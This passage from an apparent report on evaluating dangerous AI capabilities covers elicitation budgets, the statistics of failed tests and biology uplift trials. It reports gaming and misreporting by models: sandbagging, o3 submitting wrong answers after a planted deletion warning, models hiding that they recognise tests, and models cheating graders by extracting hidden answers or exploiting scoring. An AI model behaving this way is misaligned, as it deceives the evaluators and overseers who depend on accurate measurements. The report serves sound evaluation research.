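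A fixed budget also becomes less adequate as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually did better at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. An evaluator who keeps last year's budget to make results comparable may therefore underestimate this year's model by more than last year's.

But more tokens do not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated a range of token limits for two models. The vast majority of their successes took less than 2.5 million tokens, and allowing 5 million added almost nothing. One of the models may have been spending tokens without making progress. Performance on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, barely changed as the limit rose. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) instead applied lower budgets to completed runs and found that success on Cybench rose with the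 budget, though unevenly. Evaluators therefore have to check how the particular model responds to a larger budget.

Records of failed runs can help show whether a larger token budget might have changed the result. On TerminalBench, among runs where the model learned whether its answers were correct, 39% of the failures had used up all their tokens. Those that ran out of tokens are weak evidence that the model couldn't do the task. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept giving much the same answer. More tokens would probably not have helped in those runs, although a different scaffold might have.

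McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets, and Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold to see whether the score depends on the scaffold used. A developer who claims that a model lacks a capability should do both, and should show that a larger budget no longer improves performance under more than one scaffold.

### Improvements made after the test

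Even a thorough test can become outdated while the model stays the same. Project Naptime's better scaffold, for example, brought out abilities in GPT-4 Turbo that an earlier test had missed. New tools, prompting methods and fine-tuning techniques can improve models that evaluators have already tested. Cheaper computing would have a similar effect, since criminals might later be able to afford an amount of computing that none of them could afford when the model was released.

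The original results cannot reveal this kind of under-elicitation. It shows only when someone runs the old model again with new methods.

Clymer suggests forecasting such improvements and monitoring for them. In practice, evaluators treat a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones. They test under conditions that conservatively represent the current deployment, then repeat the test as scaffolds and training methods advance. This works only if the interval between tests is shorter than the time in which a dangerous improvement could arrive, and if the developer can still restrict the model after a bad result.

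METR relied partly on a forecast when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It aggressively extrapolated its time-horizon trend six months ahead and concluded that, if trends held, further development would pose low risk along the pathways it considered. It could not rule out a sharp break in the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. METR also drew on the model's reasoning traces, the text it produces while working through a problem, and on statements from OpenAI about elicitation and expected capabilities. If those statements overstated how well OpenAI had elicited the model's capabilities, the forecast would start too low.

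### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. The model might hide a dangerous ability for strategic reasons. A developer might cause sandbagging by accident, for instance by trying to erase dangerous knowledge with a method that only conceals it. Training a model not to refuse openly could also teach it to fail quietly instead. Or someone might train the model to cheat on safety tests.

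In some early experiments, the researchers supplied the reason to underperform. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming, describes the paper it credits with coining the term "sandbagging". In that paper, researchers gave a model standing instructions to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and the model did so. In another study, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without this warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Obeying an instruction to fail shows only that a model can sandbag. The mathematics experiment comes closer to showing strategic underperformance, but the researchers supplied both the goal and the threat to it.

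Testing whether evaluators can recover a hidden ability requires models whose hidden abilities are already known. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The researchers could use the password to measure what each model could do, then measure how much of that performance fine-tuning recovered without the password.

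On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject could also unlock others, even those with different passwords. Poor demonstrations worked less well, however many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from some of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

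Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the hidden coding performance. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution that the training could reward. This is a problem when testing for dangerous capabilities, since evaluators may have no expert demonstrations to show the model and may never see it succeed by itself.

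Taylor and colleagues cite *The Elicitation Game* (2025) as another study of whether evaluators can recover the abilities of locked models. In their own study, they tested whether evaluators could tell which models were sandbagging. In their final game, a red team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones. The red team gave some models of both kinds odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

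A blue team, which did not know how the red team had made the five models, spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one model correctly. It suspected all three benign models and was confident that only Cedar was fit for deployment, although Cedar was a sandbagger that imitated a real, weaker model. One benign model, Yew, was a copy of a small model that the blue team already trusted, padded to look larger. The team put the probability that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, although the rules of the game probably encouraged it to exaggerate its confidence.

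In the next phase the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. It fine-tuned them on one correct demonstration of a task and checked whether their scores jumped. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team correctly changed its verdict to sandbagging. The team also became less suspicious of one benign model, but it no longer suspected Oak, the other sandbagger, so it still classified only two of the five models correctly.

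Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and the team ran out of time before it could train Oak on one. When the researchers trained Oak on one after the game, its score rose by 35 points. Training on other tasks did not reliably expose such selective sandbagging. Clymer gives an example in which evaluators train a model on five dangerous tasks and test it on five others. If the model sandbags only on one of the test tasks, the training never penalises the sandbagging.

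An evaluator who needs an accurate score can restore a model's performance without proving that it was sandbagging. Training on a single demonstration from the right task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It also raised the scores of some benign models, in one case by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so a rising score is unreliable evidence of sandbagging. For an inability argument, this extra gain errs on the safe side because it makes the model look more capable than it was.

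Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be harder to elicit from real sandbaggers than from theirs, which underperformed because of training rather than goals of their own. Both sandbaggers in the final game also came from the same base model. The study covered ten models across two games and had a single blue team, so the researchers could not estimate their methods' *test sensitivity*, the probability that a test detects a capability the model has.

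### Signs of sandbagging and the limits of training

Clymer suggests looking for unusual patterns in a model's scores. A model that sandbags on a few tasks may fail easy questions while answering harder ones, or fall below the trend of earlier models. If it sandbags on many tasks, ordinary training to improve the model is more likely to remove the behaviour. This check can fail if a model imitates a weaker one, as Cedar did so closely that the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts.

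Taylor and colleagues' blue team also used *probes*, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes gave high readings for Cedar across many tasks, so they outperformed both transcripts and prompts in the first phase. But the double negatives also triggered high readings, and the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

Fine-tuning also has limits. Supervised training needs someone who can demonstrate good performance, but a model may work best in ways that people do not. According to Clymer, AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so they might perform worse if they learned to copy people. If a model's ability exceeds that of the people who write the demonstrations or grade the answers, there is no reason to expect training to bring out all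 of it.

Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations, but a model could avoid trying the strategies that would earn a reward. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*. Clymer thinks overseers could often counter it by telling the model to pursue a particular strategy and checking that it does. That helps only if they can think of the strategy.

A model that sandbags only during tests has to recognise them, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's model o3 was given a chemistry test with a hidden note warning that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing set, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Clymer had thought that the models of the time could barely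 reason this way. The o3 result suggests that some models now can, at least when the test itself supplies a motive.

O'Brien also reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention one. These figures don't show that Opus 4.6 concealed any ability, since a model can recognise a test without underperforming on it.

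O'Brien recommends that developers keep models' reasoning readable and give independent evaluators more time and deeper access, including access to the models' internal activity. He also recommends stronger monitoring after release, which may catch an ability that the tests missed, but only after people have started using the model.

### How much elicitation is enough

A critic can object that more effort might have revealed the capability. Clymer replies that evaluators concerned with human misuse need only match the relevant adversary, and Barnett and Thiergart concede a similar point. In Clymer's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger than the pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. If the contractors cannot get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either.

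This is a reasonable standard for a claim about misuse, and evaluators can check it by comparing labour and skills. But it depends on who the adversary is, since a hundred contractors may be less capable than a state's intelligence service. The comparison also does not cover a model that acts on its own, for which evaluators still need the premises of generalization-bounding elicitation.

The reply is weakest when a developer releases the weights openly. Suppose the contractors work for four weeks, or about 16,000 hours in total. If 50,000 people download the model and each spends an hour experimenting with it, they will do three times as much work. Most of that work will be harmless and much of it unskilled, but if one person publishes a method that works, a terrorist who lacks the skill to discover it can still use it.

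Clymer points out that the red team can keep up with the terrorist by reading the same publications. That is enough if the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the red team can test it again and the developer can restrict it. With open weights, the red team can still retest the model, but the developer cannot recall the copies. Before release, the developer would have to anticipate everything the machine-learning research community might achieve with the model, which Clymer thinks it probably cannot do.

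Open release also changes what counts as having a capability. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For example, a prompt for a translation test should not include a dictionary. They note that this definition leaves out capabilities that users could easily bring out by fine-tuning. Before releasing weights, evaluators therefore need to fine-tune the model for the dangerous task and leave a margin for better methods that others may develop later.

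## Weighing a failed test

When a model fails a test, either it lacks the capability or the test missed it. How far the failure should lower P(C), and with it P(H), depends on how likely the test was to detect the capability in a model that has it. This likelihood depends partly on the number of attempts, whose effect is the easiest to calculate.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model attempts a task 30 times and fails every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate:

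p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 30 straight failures, the upper limit on a model's success rate is 9.5%, because a model with a higher rate would fail 30 times in a row less than 5% of the time. The limit falls to 3.0% after 100 straight failures and 1.0% after 300. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials. They warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because none of a few patients had a bad reaction.

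A success rate of 9.5% would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since ten attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Much lower rates can matter too, and a short test will usually miss them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working Firefox exploits in two of several hundred attempts. If it made 400 attempts, its success rate was 0.5%, and a test of 30 attempts would have had an 86% chance of producing no successes.

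The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks are less informative than single attempts at 300 tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the standard correction, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 attempts count as about 158, and the upper limit rises from 1.0% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from one expert as a single trial if the expert adapts each prompt to the model's previous reply.

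### How many attempts a claim of absence needs

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal test. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold p₀ and initially assumes that the model's success rate is at least that high. The evaluator rejects this assumption only if the results would be improbable under it. "Absent" therefore means that the model succeeds less often than p₀, not that it never succeeds.

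With a threshold of 1%, the evaluator needs 299 straight failures. Thirty would not be enough, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 74% chance of failing 30 times in a row.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities were statistically underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. An underpowered test has too few trials to be likely to show that the rate is below the threshold, even when it is. The tests in those reports were too small to support the claims, though the models may still have lacked the capabilities. Someone could also dispute the implied thresholds, since a higher threshold requires fewer trials.

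Evaluators can save trials by checking the results as they arrive, provided that they fix the stopping rule in advance. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) sets out the classic rule, Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the evaluators want to distinguish a dangerous success rate of 10% from a tolerable one of 1%, with a 5% risk of error either way. They keep a running score:

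- Each failed attempt adds ln(0.99/0.90), or about 0.095, in favour of the lower rate.
- Each success subtracts ln(10), or about 2.3.
- They stop and accept the lower rate when the score reaches 2.94, or the higher rate when it falls to −2.94.

A sequential test can stop after 31 straight failures, but a single success along the way postpones that by about 25 attempts. A test with a fixed number of attempts and the same error risks needs 61. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential procedure uses up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent.

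Testing for many capabilities takes more trials of each one. If an evaluator accepts a 5% risk of a false all-clear on each of 20 capabilities, the risk of at least one false all-clear can be much higher than 5%. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive for this setting, divides the 5% among the 20 tests, so each capability needs 597 straight failures instead of 299 to show a success rate below 1%. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) call this kind of correction simple and robust but conservative, and derive tighter limits in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*.

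### Repeating a weak method

These limits apply only to the success rate under the method used. A thousand failures with a poor scaffold show that the model rarely succeeds with that scaffold, but it might do better with a better one. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the trial studied and for how long.

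Test sensitivity depends on both the method and the number of attempts. Suppose a method brings out the capability in 80% of the models that have it, and each of those models succeeds on 5% of attempts. The other 20% never succeed under this method, perhaps because they need a tool that the evaluators did not provide. Thirty attempts per model would detect the capability in 63% of capable models, and 300 attempts would detect it in almost 80%, which is the limit for this method however many attempts are made.

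A long run of failures may also come from a broken task or grader, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends suspecting one before concluding that the model is incapable. Running a known correct solution through the grader is an easy check. The test logs may also show that something other than a lack of ability caused the failures. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), errors in using tools account for more than 50% of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. Some of those errors reflect real limits of the model, but others might disappear with a better interface.

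The philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a *severe test* expresses the same requirement. As Rubin (2025) summarises it, a hypothesis passes a severe test only if it would probably have failed, or done less well, if it were false. A model's failure on a test is therefore weak evidence that it lacks a capability if a model with that capability would probably have failed too.

### From a failed test to the probability of harm

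A worked example can show how much sensitivity matters. All the figures in it are invented. Before testing, an assessor believes that:

- the model has the capability with probability P(C) = 0.30;
- harm would follow with probability P(H|C) = 0.02 if it does;
- harm would follow with probability P(H|not C) = 0.0005 if it doesn't, because the harm could also come about through the model in another way.

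The starting probability of harm is 0.30 × 0.02 + 0.70 × 0.0005 = 0.00635, or about 0.64%.

Now the model fails a test with a sensitivity of 0.9. Suppose the test has no false positives, so a model without the capability always fails. There are two ways to get a failure:

1. The model has the capability and the test misses it: 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03.
2. The model lacks the capability: 0.70 × 1 = 0.70.

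Given the failed test, the probability that the model has the capability is the first figure divided by the sum of both, 0.03 / 0.73, or 4.1%. Putting this into the equation gives P(H) = 0.041 × 0.02 + 0.959 × 0.0005, or about 0.13%.

With a sensitivity of 0.5, the first figure becomes 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. P(C) is then 0.15 / 0.85, or 17.6%, and P(H) is about 0.39%.

| Situation | P(C) | P(H) |
|---|---|---|
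| Before the test | 30% | 0.64% |
| Failure, sensitivity 0.9 | 4.1% | 0.13% |
| Failure, sensitivity 0.5 | 17.6% | 0.39% |
| Success | 100% | 2% |

The failure cuts the probability of harm to about a fifth of its earlier value with the sensitive test, but only to about three fifths with the weaker one. Even a perfect test could not bring it below 0.05%, the value of P(H|not C). After a success, P(H) is 2% because the assessor assumed 2% for P(H|C). The test did not measure P(H|C), so if that assumption is wrong by a factor of ten, P(H) after a success is wrong by the same factor.

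If the weaker test misses half of capable models because it lacks a tool they need, it will miss the same models each time it is repeated, and P(C) will stay at 17.6%. Five failures in a row would reduce P(C) to 1.3% only if each repeat were an independent chance to catch the capability.

The result also depends on the prior. If the assessor had started with P(C) = 0.80, perhaps because a slightly weaker model had almost passed, a failure on the sensitive test would leave P(C) at 29% and P(H) at 0.61%, which is close to the risk before testing in the first example. Two assessors who agree about the test can therefore still reach different estimates of the model's risk if their priors differ.

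The calculation also leaves P(H|C) at 2% after the failure, which may be wrong because capable models that fail a test are not typical of capable models. If skilled testers couldn't bring out the ability, criminals may not manage it either, and P(H|C) should fall. But it should rise if the model was sandbagging, since that means it was willing to deceive its testers. For a model that failed the sensitive test, raising P(H|C) to 10% would increase P(H) from 0.13% to 0.46%.

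### Finding out how sensitive a test is

Kaur argues that evaluators have to measure a test's sensitivity on a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their test detects the capability in them. Without that figure, nobody can say how much a failed test should count.

A few reference models aren't enough to establish a test's sensitivity either. The formula for a run of failures also works for a run of successes, and if a test detects the capability in ten out of ten reference models, the 95% lower limit on its sensitivity is 74%. In the worked example, a sensitivity of 74% would leave P(H) at about 0.25% after a failure, nearly twice the figure for a sensitivity of 90%. The reference models also have to resemble the model under test. If that model recognises the test and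 holds back while the reference models do not, the measured sensitivity will be too high.

Sensitivity can also vary with how advanced the capability is. A test that reliably detects the ability to attack a small network might miss the ability to attack a hardened one if none of its tasks require that ability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of such testing, finds that evaluators who build up their tests over time should balance investment between more severe dangers and the current estimated frontier of capability.

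An assessor must also allow for doubt about the rest of the inability argument, such as the proxy tasks and the list of pathways. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calculated how such doubts combine in a small part of a cyber safety case, made up of seven components. An assessor needed about 99.3% confidence in each component to be 95% confident in the overall claim. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the overall claim would be only about 70%. These figures assume the components are independent and the claim needs all of them. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim could raise confidence in it.

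### Harm rates and capabilities

Many safety tests count harmful responses rather than completed tasks. A *harm rate* is the share of trials in which a model responds harmfully, for example by giving instructions for a crime. It depends on the prompts, the model's tendency to refuse, and what the model can do.

Kaur asks how much a clean result, with no harmful responses, should change an assessor's belief about the harm rate. The calculation compares the hypothesis that the model has some elevated harm rate with the hypothesis that its rate is half as high. It uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely cited set of adversarial prompts. Each figure in the table is the factor by which the assessor should multiply the odds of the elevated rate, so figures below 1 favour the lower rate.

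| Elevated harm rate | No harmful responses in 520 | One harmful response in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

If the elevated rate is 1%, a clean result is strong evidence against it, since a model with that rate would give about five harmful responses on average. A clean result provides almost no evidence if the elevated rate is 0.01%, because it is likely under both hypotheses. In that case, a single harmful response nearly doubles the odds that the model has the elevated rate.

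The two results carry equal weight at a harm rate of about 0.13%. The clean result is stronger evidence above that rate, and the single harmful response is stronger below it. Above about 0.27%, one harmful response in 520 also favours the lower rate, because a model with the elevated rate would probably have given more. At 1%, therefore, both results support the lower rate.

If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. That limit is useful for harms such as insults, but much less useful when a single response could contribute to mass casualties. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would still give no harmful responses in 59% of such tests. Kaur compared eight evaluation suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts, and concluded that they are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The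 harm rates in this comparison are assumptions, because developers publish few real ones.

A failure rate also depends on what counts as a trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2, which gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them.

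None of this shows whether a model can produce the harmful output. A model that refuses all 520 prompts may be able to answer them all once someone removes its safeguards. Kaur therefore treats capability as a separate hypothesis: that there is some way to elicit the output. One reproduced harmful output is strong evidence for this hypothesis, while finding no harmful outputs on a benchmark where harm is rare barely changes its odds, however many prompts the benchmark contains.

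That last point doesn't apply to every capability test. In the worked example, one failure on the sensitive test cut the odds of the capability tenfold. Kaur makes a similar calculation for red teams, also with illustrative figures. If a campaign draws out harm 90% of the time from a risky model and 10% of the time from an acceptable one, a single failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If it succeeds 90% of the time against both, its failure provides no evidence, so a high success rate alone doesn't make a red team's failures informative.

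### When a success misleads

The worked example also assumed no false positives. Barnett and Thiergart's view that a success proves a capability is correct only if the model used that capability to complete the task. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched past test records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for cases where a model had succeeded without using the capability being tested. They distinguish *solution contamination*, where a model gets hold of information that gives away the answer, from *grader gaming*, where it exploits a gap in the automated scoring.

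On Cybench, some models searched the internet for the hidden flags or for walkthroughs. On the centre's internal CVE-Bench, which asks models to exploit known software flaws, some instead crashed the target server by overwhelming it. Models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of the records for Cybench and 4.8% for CVE-Bench. Whether a crashed server is a false positive depends on the harm being assessed. A crash doesn't show that a model can break in and steal data, but it may be all an attacker needs to shut down a hospital's website.

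Agents can have the opportunity to cheat much more often than they cheat, so the presence of a shortcut in a task does not show that an agent took it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) audited the 36 tasks in AutoLab, a benchmark for AI agents, and found that 24 had a shortcut that could affect the score. In many cases, files used for scoring were in the agent's workspace.

A model can also pass a test, without cheating, by doing something other than the intended task. In the CyberGym benchmark, a model must reproduce a known software flaw by writing an input that triggers it. An input passes if it crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked 1,286 passes by the model GLM-5.3. They judged that 89 had triggered a different flaw and that the evidence for another 10 was insufficient.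 Not counting these 99 as passes lowers the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%.

In one case, the task concerned a flaw in how a text-rendering program reads one kind of font table. The model's input crashed a different part of the program, but it passed because the repaired version had fixed that flaw too. The pass is misleading about the assigned task but not about the model's general ability to trigger real flaws. Ding and Wu relied partly on a language model to identify the flaws, and they say the verdicts need independent validation. They also found tasks where the repair appeared incomplete, so a correct input could crash both versions and be marked as a failure.

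False positives make a success weaker evidence. Suppose 10% of models that lack the capability also pass the sensitive test in the worked example. After a success, P(C) would be 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%, and P(H) would be 1.6% instead of 2%. After a failure, P(H) would barely change, from 0.13% to 0.14%. Evaluators can usually remove much of the doubt about a success by reading the record of the run and repeating it.

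That becomes difficult when a model cheats often. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score its work.

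| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest is not a safe upper limit, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, and counting the attempt as a failure would hide that capability. The highest includes credit for long pieces of software work that the model did not do. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest would amount to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

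METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests more on the long-term trend and OpenAI's evidence than on METR's own test. To get a better measurement, METR would have to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks.

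## When the capability is present: estimating misuse by people

After a sound success on a capability test, the probability of harm is P(H|C), which the worked example assumed to be 2%. To estimate it, an assessor has to describe how the harm would happen, which depends on whether a person misuses the model or the model acts on its own. When a person misuses the model, its tendencies matter mainly because they affect whether it refuses to help.

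### Five factors in misuse

For one person over one year, the probability of causing the harm through the model is a product of five factors, each conditional on the ones before it:

P(intent) × P(access) × P(safeguards fail) × P(uplift) × P(completion)

| Factor | What has to happen | What could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The person wants to cause this harm | Records of crime and terrorism |
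| Access | They can use the model or a copy of it | Release terms, account checks, security of the weights |
| Safeguards fail | The model helps despite refusals, filters and monitoring | Attacks on the deployed system |
| Uplift | The help gets them past a step that would have stopped them | Trials of people with and without the model |
| Completion | They carry out the remaining practical steps | Laboratory trials, records of past plots |

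Suppose, using invented figures, that one user in 10,000 wants to cause the harm. Safeguards fail for one in five of these people, the model's help makes the difference for half of those, and one in ten of that half completes the other steps. Users already have access to the model, so each user's chance of causing the harm is 0.0001 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or one in a million.

A capability test bears on only one of these factors, uplift, which requires a model that can do the task. The test measures what the model produces, but uplift also depends on what the person could have done without the model. Testers also often switch the safeguards off, and the result then doesn't show whether those safeguards would fail. *FUSE* compared twelve commercial models on chemical and biological topics and found that models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted persistent attempts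 to extract it.

Anyone who can download a model can try to undo its safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes one such test on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect people out of the training data. Other researchers fine-tuned it on 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity.

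### How to measure uplift

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends comparing at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. Its main measure is the uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing. The AI-alone condition shows whether people contribute anything or merely pass on the model's answer. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, and the paper treats this as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible.

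In a small trial, that warning could easily be due to chance. If 6.6% of people can do a task unaided, there is a 58% chance that nobody in a control group of eight will manage it. If none does, a single success in the AI group would make the ratio infinite, even if the model had made no difference. One trial in the paper's review of earlier studies had groups of eight.

Small trials can also miss real uplift, which the paper considers the more serious error. It recommends recruiting enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and gives a fivefold uplift as an example. When a trial finds no significant difference, researchers should also run an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a limit set in advance.

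### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to both language models and the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models.

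From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked on five tasks that together model *reverse genetics*, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA into plasmids (small rings of DNA), and producing a virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA.

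The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work without human help. They could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that would normally block some requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

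Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The uplift ratio was therefore 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This interval is consistent with the models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

The AI group did better on some other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four of the tasks.

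After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the estimated probability of a positive effect was 85.5%. Because the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered.

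The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval excludes a fivefold uplift for these participants and models. But doubling the number of people able to make a dangerous virus would also be alarming, so excluding a fivefold effect gives little reassurance about the gravest harms.

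### From benchmark scores to laboratory work

The models in the trial had done very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to one of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026). An assessor who treated that score as a measure of uplift would have expected a large gap between the two groups.

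Forecasters had also expected the models to help. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results came out, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Assessors often have to estimate P(uplift) from expert judgement, and in this case experts overestimated both the novices' skill and the difference the models made.

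Part of the reason may be that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. Some skills are also hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

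Novices did much better with language models when the work was entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with language models also beat experts who lacked AI help on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

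The language models often did even better alone than with the novices, so the novices were not getting the models' best work. That gap could close as people gain experience, but Hong and colleagues' results give only limited support to this, since people who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

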